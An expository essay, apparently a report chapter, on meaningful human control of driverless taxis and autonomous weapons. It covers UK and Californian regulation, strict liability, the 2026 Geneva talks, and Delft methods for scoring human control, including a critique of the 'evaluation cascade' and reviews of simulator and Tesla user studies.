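Most of these British roles are set out in law but not yet in operation. The sections that extend the offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the part on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. In July much of the wider scheme still depended on secondary legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Carrilho gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

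Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September without using the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the service's cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human in the driver's seat.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless taxi break a traffic rule may issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the incident, and if the manufacturer can't correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. In the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman justifies sending the notice to the manufacturer by saying that it is "the entity responsible for correcting the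 behavior".

A ticket may improve one human driver's driving, but a notice to a driverless taxi company about an illegal U-turn can lead to a correction in thousands of taxis. This is a reason to give the company a duty to act, and it doesn't imply that anyone there deserves blame.

CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and be able to move vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a further rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. These duties concern particular vehicles, so a company needs people who can respond while the problem is happening, and it can't rely on correcting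 the software later.

### Paying without control

Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must compensate people the vehicle injures even if the keeper did nothing wrong, which is called strict liability. The victim must show who the keeper was and that the injury happened in the operation of the vehicle, but not what the keeper knew or could have prevented. The keeper can escape liability in a few cases, such as an accident caused by force majeure. Strict liability for deaths and injuries is limited to 10 million euros per accident when an automated function caused the harm, compared with 5 million for an ordinary vehicle. The limit is therefore higher in the cases where the people involved have less operational control.

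Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer may never have seen the vehicle and cannot change how it drives. It pays because it agreed to cover the risk and the law attaches liability to that agreement.

In the case of the orphaned taxi, liability is completely separate from control. If the 2018 Act applied to the taxi and somebody had kept up its insurance, a cyclist it injured could receive full compensation, even though nobody could correct the taxi or stop it from hitting the next cyclist. Strict liability can therefore provide compensation when no one has control, but it can't create a duty to act that anyone could carry out, and it gives no reason to blame the person who pays.

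A person at the controls can make compensation harder to get. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A solicitor at Anthony Gold argues in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that the safety drivers in London's robotaxis appear to exclude strict liability entirely, although this depends on how the vehicle is operating. A cyclist hit by a supervised taxi might then have to prove that somebody was at fault, which would not be necessary if the taxi were unsupervised.

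### Liability as a motive for control

One reply is that whoever has to pay for collisions will try to prevent them. A company that must compensate every injured cyclist has a reason to test its taxis' software, read their records and keep the power to correct how they drive. Even when an insurer pays first, the 2018 Act lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident, and the insurer can charge a higher premium the next year. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor interviewed by CBS News about California's notices, thinks that such pressure is the only way to force a company to do better.

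In the earlier example, taxis hit one person pushing a wheelie bin each week, and a correction is eight weeks away. If each collision costs the company an invented figure of $250,000 in compensation, carrying on would cost $2 million. If keeping the taxis off the affected streets on bin collection days would cost $1.5 million in lost fares, also an invented figure, liability gives the company a financial reason to do so. If it would cost $3 million, paying the victims is cheaper, although doubling the compensation would reverse that decision. Liability can therefore influence how a company uses its control without making it respond to the victims' safety as a moral reason.

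Managers who pay and carry on deserve blame, as do those who chose close passing to save time. A regulator can prevent managers from paying and carrying on by ordering the company to avoid those streets, whatever the cost.

Compensation also gives companies no motive to correct faults that cause no damage. Waymo's taxis passed school buses without hitting a child, so there was no injury to claim for. Traffic notices can cover such cases, but only if an officer sees them. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wants stricter rules, told CBS News that the new notices may not change much in the short term about how companies operate.

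A company with a strong motive to prevent incidents does not always succeed. When Waymo first paused its freeway service, it faced bad publicity, lost fares and possible liability for the death of a road worker. Yet its taxis had freeway incidents in November despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

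Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the DMV then imposed its freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit. Waymo could comply immediately, even though it had not yet managed to make its taxis recognise every closed lane.

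## Are decisions made in advance enough for weapons?

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone launches them, are a hard test of the claim that people can control a machine through decisions they made earlier. Waymo could take its taxis off California's freeways as soon as the DMV told it to, but a commander may be unable to call back an autonomous weapon. The radio link may fail, or the weapon may strike before anyone has time to reconsider.

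### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into arms diplomacy in the 2010s. The group is named after a treaty rule that requires states to review new weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, its principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of relevant decisions about lethal operations, and therefore morally responsible for them. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

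Others had demanded that a human stay "in the loop", so that a weapon could not attack until a person did something. This requirement is too weak, because a person who only pushes a button whenever a light comes on would meet it, despite having no information on which to base a decision. The person might also control one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, such as how the software picked the target on the screen. Even a well-placed operator may overestimate the system or react too late, just as the driver of a partly automated car might.

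The new term emphasised the quality of control, but states could accept it without agreeing on what it required. In particular, it did not specify when a person has to exercise control.

### Before launch or close to the attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report two opposing views. Mark Roorda holds that people can keep meaningful human control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, in which they plan an attack and choose the means. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

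Roorda's view needs premises something like these:

1. People control an attack if they decide what to attack, where, when and with which weapon, and can foresee the results well enough to judge them.
2. Careful planning lets people do all of this before launch.
3. Nothing essential to control is lost if the weapon then acts alone within the limits they set.
4. Therefore, people can control an autonomous weapon without deciding on each attack as it happens.

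O'Connell and Asaro's view can be set out in the same way:

1. Whether an attack is right depends on the facts at that place and moment, such as who is there and what they are doing.
2. A person controls the attack only if they can judge those facts and hold back.
3. Planners cannot judge facts that do not exist yet.
4. Therefore, somebody must decide close to the time of each attack.

Both sides can agree that planning matters. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that lists 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war and ending with the attack. People make moral decisions at many of these stages, and an operator who approves the final strike can't undo a bad decision made earlier. The two sides disagree about whether the decisions made at all the earlier stages can together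 replace one made at the last.

Asaro's own standard makes this question harder to answer. As quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), he requires that the people who verify targets and start attacks have enough time to deliberate, as well as training, information and accountability. But people usually have less time to deliberate as the attack gets closer. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between "prior control", which allows more thought, and "realtime control", which allows better information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using realtime control for late adjustments.

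### What a near-time decision adds

A decision made at the time of firing can take account of information that was not available when the weapon was activated. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an example in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A combatant may surrender or be wounded after somebody activates a weapon but before it fires. International law then protects the combatant, but the weapon may not detect the change.

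How much this matters depends on the delay between the decision and the strike. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour brings a 1% chance of something happening that would make the attack wrong. The cumulative chance is about 0.17% after ten minutes and 21% after 24 hours. A near-time decision therefore adds little for a weapon that strikes within minutes and a great deal for one that searches all day, provided that the person deciding can see what has changed.

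A near-time decision also gives someone the chance to refrain. A soldier may decline to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, even though the law permits it. Planners could program a weapon to spare people who are washing, but they could not list every situation in which a decent person would hold back.

For this purpose, a power to approve an attack is better than a power to veto it. If the enemy jams the radio, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that merely allows a veto goes ahead. However, requiring approval has a military disadvantage, because approval is hardest to obtain where autonomy is most useful. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomous weapons: communications may fail, events may move too fast for a human operator, and there may be too many machines for the available operators.

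The last thing a decision made just before an attack might add is respect for the person targeted. Gisel says that weapons aimed at people reduce them to data, which sensors capture and algorithms analyse. On this view, somebody should at least consider a person before killing them, however good the sensors are. One objection is that artillery crews have long killed people they could not see and knew nothing about. Such a decision can also be perfunctory. An operator who approves 200 attacks an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to consider anyone. Respect is therefore a reason to require real attention, which deciding just before the attack does not guarantee.

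### The torpedo and the mine

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that a system is under meaningful human control when people make all the moral decisions. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made beforehand. In their example, a guided torpedo does not seem to make a moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made that decision when they fired it.

They then describe two weapons that are harder to classify.

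| Weapon | What people decide beforehand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | Which ship to attack, and when to fire | How the torpedo reaches that ship |
| Naval mine that recognises a ship's sound | Where to lay the mine, and which sound sets it off | When a ship with that sound comes, and what it is doing there |
| Unmanned vessel that attacks threats | Where it patrols, and how it classifies threats | Whether a particular ship is a threat |

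They conclude that there is a spectrum with no clear boundary, and that experts must judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its commands.

The torpedo is a good example for Roorda because people chose a particular ship and the delay is short. But the decision to fire is still partly a bet that nothing important will change before impact. If the ship surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, the torpedo carries out a decision that the crew who fired it would no longer make. The example shows that the bet can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that the delay is morally irrelevant.

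The rule against machines making moral decisions is also so strict that, taken literally, it would forbid driverless taxis. Van Diggelen and colleagues call a decision moral if it affects human values, and they allow a machine to move on its own because they don't consider movement morally sensitive. That may be true of a robot crossing an empty field, but a driverless taxi's movements determine how much room a cyclist gets. It seems better to ask how much people left to the machine when they made their decision, and whether they could foresee what might happen as a result.

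### Advance control directives

To make such foresight possible, Devitt suggests that armed forces write "advance control directives" for autonomous systems. These resemble advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People with the proper authority would consult experts, decide without time pressure which actions a system may take in future, and record this in an explicit agreement.

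Commanders would first have to learn how the system behaves, through simulations, exercises and trials. If the system acts too fast for people to follow, as some cyber defences do, a simulation can slow it down so that they can work through each decision. If it does almost nothing for weeks, like a vehicle on long undersea patrols, a simulation can speed it up. For a swarm of robots, engineers could run many simulations and show commanders how the results vary.

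This would give people the deliberation time Asaro demands, but at an earlier stage. It would also help with tracing, since investigators could compare what a weapon did with what named people had authorised.

Two differences weaken the medical analogy. A patient makes decisions about their own body, whereas a commander makes them about people who have not consented. Also, a doctor reads a directive before acting on it, and can consider whether a patient who refused a ventilator meant to refuse one for a single night after routine surgery. Once a weapon has lost contact, no person can consider whether its directive fits the situation.

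Devitt prefers to speak of command, which can secure responsibility without constant direct control. Commanders are indeed responsible for soldiers whose movements they don't directly control. But a soldier can recognise that an order has become unlawful and refuse to carry it out, and can be blamed for obeying it anyway. A commander loses this safeguard when using autonomous weapons.

Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns. If a weapon isn't predictable enough, its directive records what people wanted it to do but doesn't ensure that it does so. Limits on time, area and number of shots depend less on prediction. If a directive allows a weapon two hours, one square kilometre and four shots, and engineers enforce these limits reliably, the commander knows roughly how much harm is possible, though not who will suffer it.

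### When the weapon selects the target

A crew that fires a torpedo chooses which ship to attack, but when a weapon selects its own targets, people choose only a description of them, and the weapon attacks whatever it classifies as fitting that description.

Diplomats argued about this difference in Geneva in September 2026. According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a campaigner who attended, the ICRC and five countries, including Pakistan and Brazil, wanted a draft text to refer to a "group of specific targets". They feared that the alternative, "the specific group of targets", would let a data profile define the group. The article's hypothetical example is a profile of people in khaki tops with backpacks who are carrying something long, which a farmer with a tool could match. The final text kept "the specific group of targets".

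If the weapon attacks the farmer, its sensors may have worked perfectly, because he matches the profile. The fault is in the profile that people approved. They are responsible for approving it, much as an engineer is responsible for a taxi's braking threshold, but they made no decision about this particular farmer.

A description can also become much more dangerous even if the weapon doesn't change. Suppose a profile matches 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians, and a commander could use it in either of two places. All the numbers are invented.

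| Place | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters who match | Civilians who match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 400 | 50 | 380 | 1 |
| Town | 40 | 5,000 | 38 | 100 |

Almost everyone who matches the profile at the front line is a fighter, but in the town 72% of those who match are civilians. If most of the fighters leave the front line and families return, the people there who match a profile the commander approved in the morning may be mainly civilians by the evening. A decision made in advance about a description is therefore only as good as the commander's knowledge of who will be there.

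Planners may not know which machine will select the target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari observes that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the part that identifies a target may change with the circumstances. Roorda's argument requires the commander who approves an attack to foresee its results, which a commander can hardly do with such a network unless somebody has tested the possible combinations of its parts.

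### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Sari quotes its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under this description, no person has operational control during the attack.

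The experts also wrote in their report, as quoted by OhmyNews, "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". This means people must judge which measures are necessary to comply with the laws of war, and carry them out. They might, for example, restrict where and when a drone can operate, or make sure it can stop if civilians appear. The quoted sentence doesn't specify when people must exercise judgement, so supporters of either Roorda or Asaro could accept it.

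Diplomats disputed whether "judgment" or "control" should come first. Drafts had referred to "human judgment and control", but the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control and human judgment", and this order prevailed. Egypt's delegate objected that a state might then claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. The sentence about exercising judgement, which Ireland and Norway pressed for, partly addresses that objection.

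Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the requirement of human control and judgement but criticised the experts for removing references to ethical considerations, to predictability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the removal of design and development should also worry anyone who relies on decisions made in advance, since designers make many of them.

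The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

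The original term is still used outside the negotiated text. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

### How weapons differ from driverless taxis

Decisions made in advance are sometimes enough for a weapon. Gisel describes defence systems on warships that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Sailors oversee the systems but do not approve each shot, because the missiles come too fast. He considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas, where the targets have identifiable signatures. Requiring a near-time decision for each attack by any autonomous weapon would forbid these systems too, without protecting many people.

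Weapons therefore differ from taxis largely in predictability and stakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that an enemy may use human shields or hide fighters in hospitals. A taxi doesn't normally have to deal with cyclists trying to deceive it. A taxi company can also measure how its vehicles behave over millions of miles on similar streets. A weapon's past record is a poor guide because an enemy who learns how it selects targets has a reason to change tactics.

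Greater predictability would remove only part of the difference between weapons and taxis. A taxi usually kills someone because something has gone wrong, but a weapon aimed at people kills when it works as intended. A taxi company has to justify the risk it imposes on everyone near its vehicles, while someone who sends a weapon to kill people has to justify killing each of them. "He matched the profile" is a poor justification if nobody checked whether the profile was right about him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See, among others, the stronger view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is.

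That principle concerns what people owe to those they intend to kill, and it could hold even if a commander had excellent control of the weapon. It therefore gives no reason to think that a driverless taxi must be outside moral control. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. Better engineering might take a weapon out of the first category but not the second. In December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* argued specifically for banning the second.

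## How much moral control is enough, and can it be measured?

Moral control has no obvious threshold, but a ban on a kind of weapon needs one, so that any given weapon is either allowed or forbidden. A taxi company, for example, may understand its vehicles fairly well, correct most faults within weeks and answer some of the complaints it receives. Regulators who decide whether its taxis may use the road need to know how much control the company has and how much it should have. Researchers, most of them at Delft, have tried to assess how much control there is with scores, checklists and experiments, but they have done much less to establish how much is enough.

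### Why control comes in degrees

A machine can meet either of the theory's two conditions to a greater or lesser extent. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. Some thermometers are slow, and some are accurate only within a certain range. A taxi can also respond slowly to a reason, or respond to the passenger's reasons but not the cyclist's. A taxi that gives cyclists enough room 99 times in 100 tracks their safety better than one that does so 90 times in 100.

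Tracing is also a matter of degree, because people can know more or less about a machine. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that a person is more meaningfully in control the more practical skill and theoretical knowledge they have. Several people can each have some control of the same system. For example, a remote assistant may be good at responding to a taxi's requests for help without knowing how the software detects a bus, while an engineer may know exactly how the detection works but never assist a taxi.

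Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made both conditions necessary, so strength in one may not make up for weakness in the other. The simplest way to combine this with degrees of control is to set a minimum for each condition and let control vary above it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not say where the minimum lies. They consider it beyond the theory's scope to determine how much control someone must have to be a suitable bearer of responsibility, and think the answer depends partly on cultural and social matters.

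### The evaluation cascade

Simeon Calvert and other Delft researchers devised an "evaluation cascade" to score how far a system meets the tracing condition. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor considers four aspects in order:

1. Operation: how far each candidate exerts operational control.
2. Human involvement: how far a person is involved.
3. Understanding: how well that person can understand and use the system.
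4. Awareness of responsibility: how well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it.

The assessor gives every candidate a score for each aspect on a six-point scale, which seems to run from 0 to 5. The score for an aspect is the highest that any candidate gets, because if one person performs perfectly, it matters less that others don't. The assessor then works through the four aspects in order, carrying forward the lowest score so far, so the final result is the lowest of the four aspect scores.

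If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score of candidate *i* on aspect *j*, the final result is

min over *j* of ( max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*) ).

The order of the aspects therefore does not affect the final result, although it shows where the score first falls. In the published example, a car that either a person or software can drive scores 5 for operation and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 each for understanding and awareness of responsibility, so its result is 2 out of 5.

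The cascade's two rules suit this kind of scale because they only pick out higher and lower scores. An assessor can judge that one engineer understands a taxi better than another, but not how much better, so adding or averaging the scores would be a mistake. But the cascade also compares scores for different aspects, which makes sense only if a 3 for understanding represents as much control as a 3 for awareness of responsibility. If an assessor marks understanding strictly and awareness generously, the result will mostly reflect understanding.

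The scores are also subjective, and two assessors could disagree about the same taxi. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the table a compressed version that its users, typically policymakers and engineers, can expand. Judging a system part by part can make the scores less vague. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) divides such systems into core components, mainly those of the vehicle and the driver, so that manufacturers and licensing authorities can trace the chain of control through them.

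### Scoring a driverless taxi

Suppose an assessor scores a company's driverless taxi. The company's engineers know the software well but consider street safety the managers' responsibility. The safety manager fully accepts that she must answer for injuries, but she knows little about how the taxi detects people. All scores here are illustrative.

| | Operation | Human involvement | Understanding | Awareness of responsibility |
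|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| Passenger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote assistant | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Engineer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety manager | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Carried forward, counting only people** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Carried forward, if software counts for operation** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only people count as operators, the taxi scores 0 because nobody steers it, and no later score can raise the result. Every driverless vehicle would score 0, even one whose makers understood it perfectly and accepted full responsibility. The cascade would then contradict the theory it is meant to apply, which doesn't require any person to have operational control. If software also counts as an operator, the taxi scores 4.

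The published account can be read as counting only human agents' scores or as also counting the software's. Its rule takes "the highest score from all human agents", but in the example the scores of 5 and 4 for the first two aspects appear to belong to the automated driving system. The cascade is usable for driverless vehicles only if the software's score counts for operation. That score should not count for human involvement, though, because a taxi could then do well on that aspect with no people involved.

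When software counts towards the operation score, nearly every driverless vehicle will score 4 or 5 on that aspect, because something is always operating a moving taxi. The other three aspects will therefore decide the result.

The taxi's score of 4 is also far too high. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and nobody at this company comes close. The cascade combines the engineer's 4 for understanding with the manager's 4 for awareness, as if one person had earned both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described this responsibility gap using programmers and commanders, and the cascade fails to detect it.

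The published example doesn't show the problem. Nobody in it scored above 2 for either kind of understanding, so no single person could have scored above 2 for both.

An assessor can correct the fault by reversing the two steps for the last three aspects, first finding each person's lowest score across the three and then taking the highest of these. The passenger gets 0 and the other three people get 1 each, so the taxi scores 1. This method can never give a higher result than the original one, because a person's lowest score cannot exceed the highest score on any of the three aspects. It also gives the company a reason to improve. If the manager learned enough about the software to raise her understanding from 1 to 3, the corrected score would rise from 1 to 3, but the original would stay at 4.

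A defender of the original rule could reply that a company can meet the condition as a group if its members share what they know. But the cascade gives the same score of 4 to a company where the engineer and the manager have never met. To score a group, an assessor would need another aspect that measures how well its members combine their knowledge.

Even the corrected cascade measures only tracing. The managers who chose to pass cyclists closely to save time might score 5 on every aspect, since they understand their taxis thoroughly and know whom the cyclists will blame. The orphaned taxi might also score 5 on every aspect if the retired safety manager's past involvement counts. She should score low on the power to change the taxi, but the cascade doesn't include that aspect.

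### Measuring responsiveness to reasons

Tracking is harder to score, because an assessor must first decide which reasons a taxi should respond to. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a 2020 attempt by Calvert and Mecacci to build the reasons into equations. In their simulated case, a highly automated vehicle on a city street gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The equations cover only the factors relevant to this case. The researchers had to rely on assumptions where evidence was missing, and they wrote no equations for some influences, such as how a society's values change the risks it accepts.

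This shows that engineers can make a vehicle respond to a reason once somebody has expressed it in numbers. It doesn't establish how many seconds of a passenger's time are worth a given increase in danger to a cyclist, so a vehicle that follows the equations perfectly may still be carrying out a bad decision.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) tests more directly whether AI models that choose driving actions from images and text respond to explicit human reasons in a systematic way that people can interpret. The test needs no driver and no access to the model's inner workings, so it suits driverless vehicles better than most methods do. For example, an assessor could present the same scene behind the cyclist with and without a sick passenger and compare the model's decisions.

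A model that responds to a reason when somebody states it may fail to detect the same reason on the street. Assessors would therefore have to test the whole vehicle as well as the part that makes decisions.

### Four properties to check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They brainstormed ways to achieve meaningful human control and the two conditions, then sorted the ideas into themes. The properties are meant to help people who build any kind of AI system, and the paper applies them to automated vehicles and to software that assesses job applicants' video interviews.

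| Property | What an assessor could check in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate, and it stays within them | Whether the company has written down where its taxis should not drive, even if they are able to |
| People and machine have compatible representations of each other and the situation | Whether a remote assistant and the taxi agree that the vehicle ahead is a school bus |
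| Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Whether the person who must answer for injuries can take the taxis off the road |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions with those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Whether records lead from a manoeuvre to the person who approved the software behind it |

The first property extends the operational design domain into a "moral operational design domain", which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which a person can use to hurt someone but ought to use only on nails. A taxi might be technically able to drive past a school as the children come out, but its company might decide it should take another street.

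The third property addresses the gap in the cascade. The orphaned taxi lacks this property because its retired manager is answerable for a machine she can no longer control. The property also rules out moral crumple zones, in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

However, a company could make responsibility match authority by reducing both, even to the point where nobody can stop the taxis and nobody has to answer for them. The fourth property prevents this because it requires people who are aware of their responsibility. An assessor should therefore check the properties together and not give credit for one that a company has met by neglecting another.

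Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues intend the properties to help determine how far a system is under meaningful human control, but the properties are questions to investigate and do not produce a score. The lack of a score makes it harder to compare two taxi companies, but also harder for a company to hide one serious weakness behind a respectable total.

### Following the routes of correction

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) looks at the whole network of people around a machine. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related ideas, and derived nine principles for putting meaningful human control into practice. Some restate parts of the theory, such as the tracking and tracing conditions. Others add practical demands, such as involving a wide range of people in the design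 and providing a backup in case something fails, which Calvert notes the existing theory had not included.

His framework arranges the people and organisations in three layers, according to how closely they influence the machine. For a driverless taxi, the nearest layer contains the vehicle, its passenger and any remote staff. The next contains the designers, the people who train users, and the street and everyone on it. The outermost contains government, regulators and society. An assessor identifies the parts of the system, examines the near and distant influences on the vehicle, and works out how each person exerts control over the vehicle and how the vehicle responds to their reasons.

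This procedure is best at finding missing connections. Calvert distinguishes two ways in which control can improve after a machine enters service. In "explicit distal updating", people at a distance deliberately make a change, such as a manufacturer sending out new software or a regulator changing the rules. In "implicit proximal updating", the user or the machine learns from experience. A diagram of the orphaned taxi would have no line from any designer to the vehicle, so an assessor would see at once that nobody could correct it. A diagram of Waymo's service in Austin would show that the school district could complain to the company but could not directly change what the taxis did.

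Calvert counts a machine's own learning as a way to increase control, but this is doubtful because learning made Matthias's lift unpredictable. A taxi that learned on the road might track cyclists' reasons better, but its engineers would understand it less well unless someone tested what it had learned. An assessor should therefore consider that such learning may improve tracking but weaken tracing.

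The framework also offers little guidance on how to tell whether a machine responds to human reasons. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, and that people would have to define and validate the reasons separately for each system. A diagram can show that a regulator has influence over a taxi, but not whether the taxi leaves enough room for a bicycle.

### Drivers in a simulator

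Scores and diagrams depend on an assessor's judgement, so some researchers have studied people using automated cars. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft to drive in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h on a rural road, and participants had a steering wheel but no pedals. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, which had five oncoming vehicles.

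Each person drove once without automation, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation push on the wheel together, and the person continuously corrects the automation by feel. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering if the person turns the wheel with enough force, and gradually resumes once the person has relaxed for more than a second.

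On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them. Participants knew that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene. After each drive they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The statements covered three of the four properties. The researchers left out the fourth, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same for both kinds of steering.

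They had also predicted how the drivers' behaviour would differ between the two kinds.

| Measure | Prediction for haptic shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | Shorter |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | Lower |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Higher |
| Conflict between the driver's steering and the car's | Less | No clear difference |
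| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the path the car was following | More | No clear difference |

The largest differences were in reaction time and takeovers, but these are also the hardest to interpret because George and colleagues defined both measures differently for the two kinds of control. They counted a reaction in haptic shared control from the moment the driver began to push against the automation, and in traded control from the change in who had authority over the steering. Part of each difference may therefore come from the definitions. The longer time to a collision is better evidence that haptic shared control helped, because it was defined the same way for both.

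George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the car. They highlight the finding that drivers felt less understood by the car when the two steered against each other more. This is plausible, but the researchers tested each prediction at the 5% level, so even if none of the 15 links were real, chance would produce about 0.75 apparent successes on average. Someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on this link.

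In written answers after the drives, participants reported having less control when what the car was set to do differed from what they wanted, when it resisted their steering or when they felt unsafe. They reported having more control when the car's guidance was gentle and matched what they wanted to do.

George and colleagues offer the results as preliminary evidence for their method and warn against generalising from 24 similar people. The drives also included eight failures in about 14 minutes, while real drivers may go for months without one. The experiment therefore can't show how well drivers would notice a failure after a long period of monitoring, when attention tends to lapse.

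### Interviews with Tesla users

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable Full Self-Driving Beta in everyday traffic. The Zoom interviews averaged 78 minutes. The researchers looked for evidence of tracking in users' comments on whether the car behaved as they expected, and of tracing in their comments on their own role, confidence and responsibility.

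*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), an earlier paper on Tesla users, explains how to apply tracking to a driver. It divides the driver's reasons into moral reasons, such as obeying regulations, and the strategic, tactical and operational reasons in Michon's scheme. For example, if a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car satisfies that reason when the driver considers the lane change smooth.

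Suryana and colleagues found that the cars failed to meet drivers' expectations of safety because of technical limitations, bad weather and poor roads. Drivers were sometimes dissatisfied even when the car performed well technically. Tracing was weaker where users did not consistently follow the safety instructions, and it varied with their confidence and with which of the two systems they used.

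The sample is large for a study of this kind, but it isn't representative. The researchers recruited mostly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected the users of Full Self-Driving Beta partly by their safety scores. The interviewers didn't ask about meaningful human control because the interviews were conducted for an earlier project. An advantage of this is that participants couldn't adjust their answers to fit the theory.

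A more serious problem is that the study uses "expectations" in place of "reasons". A driver who expects the car to exceed the speed limit may be pleased when it does, and a driver who expects very little will rarely be disappointed. Neither driver's satisfaction shows that the car tracks the reasons that ought to count, so Veluwenkamp's objection to motivating reasons applies here too. The interviews are better evidence of whether drivers feel the car suits them than of whether it is under moral control.

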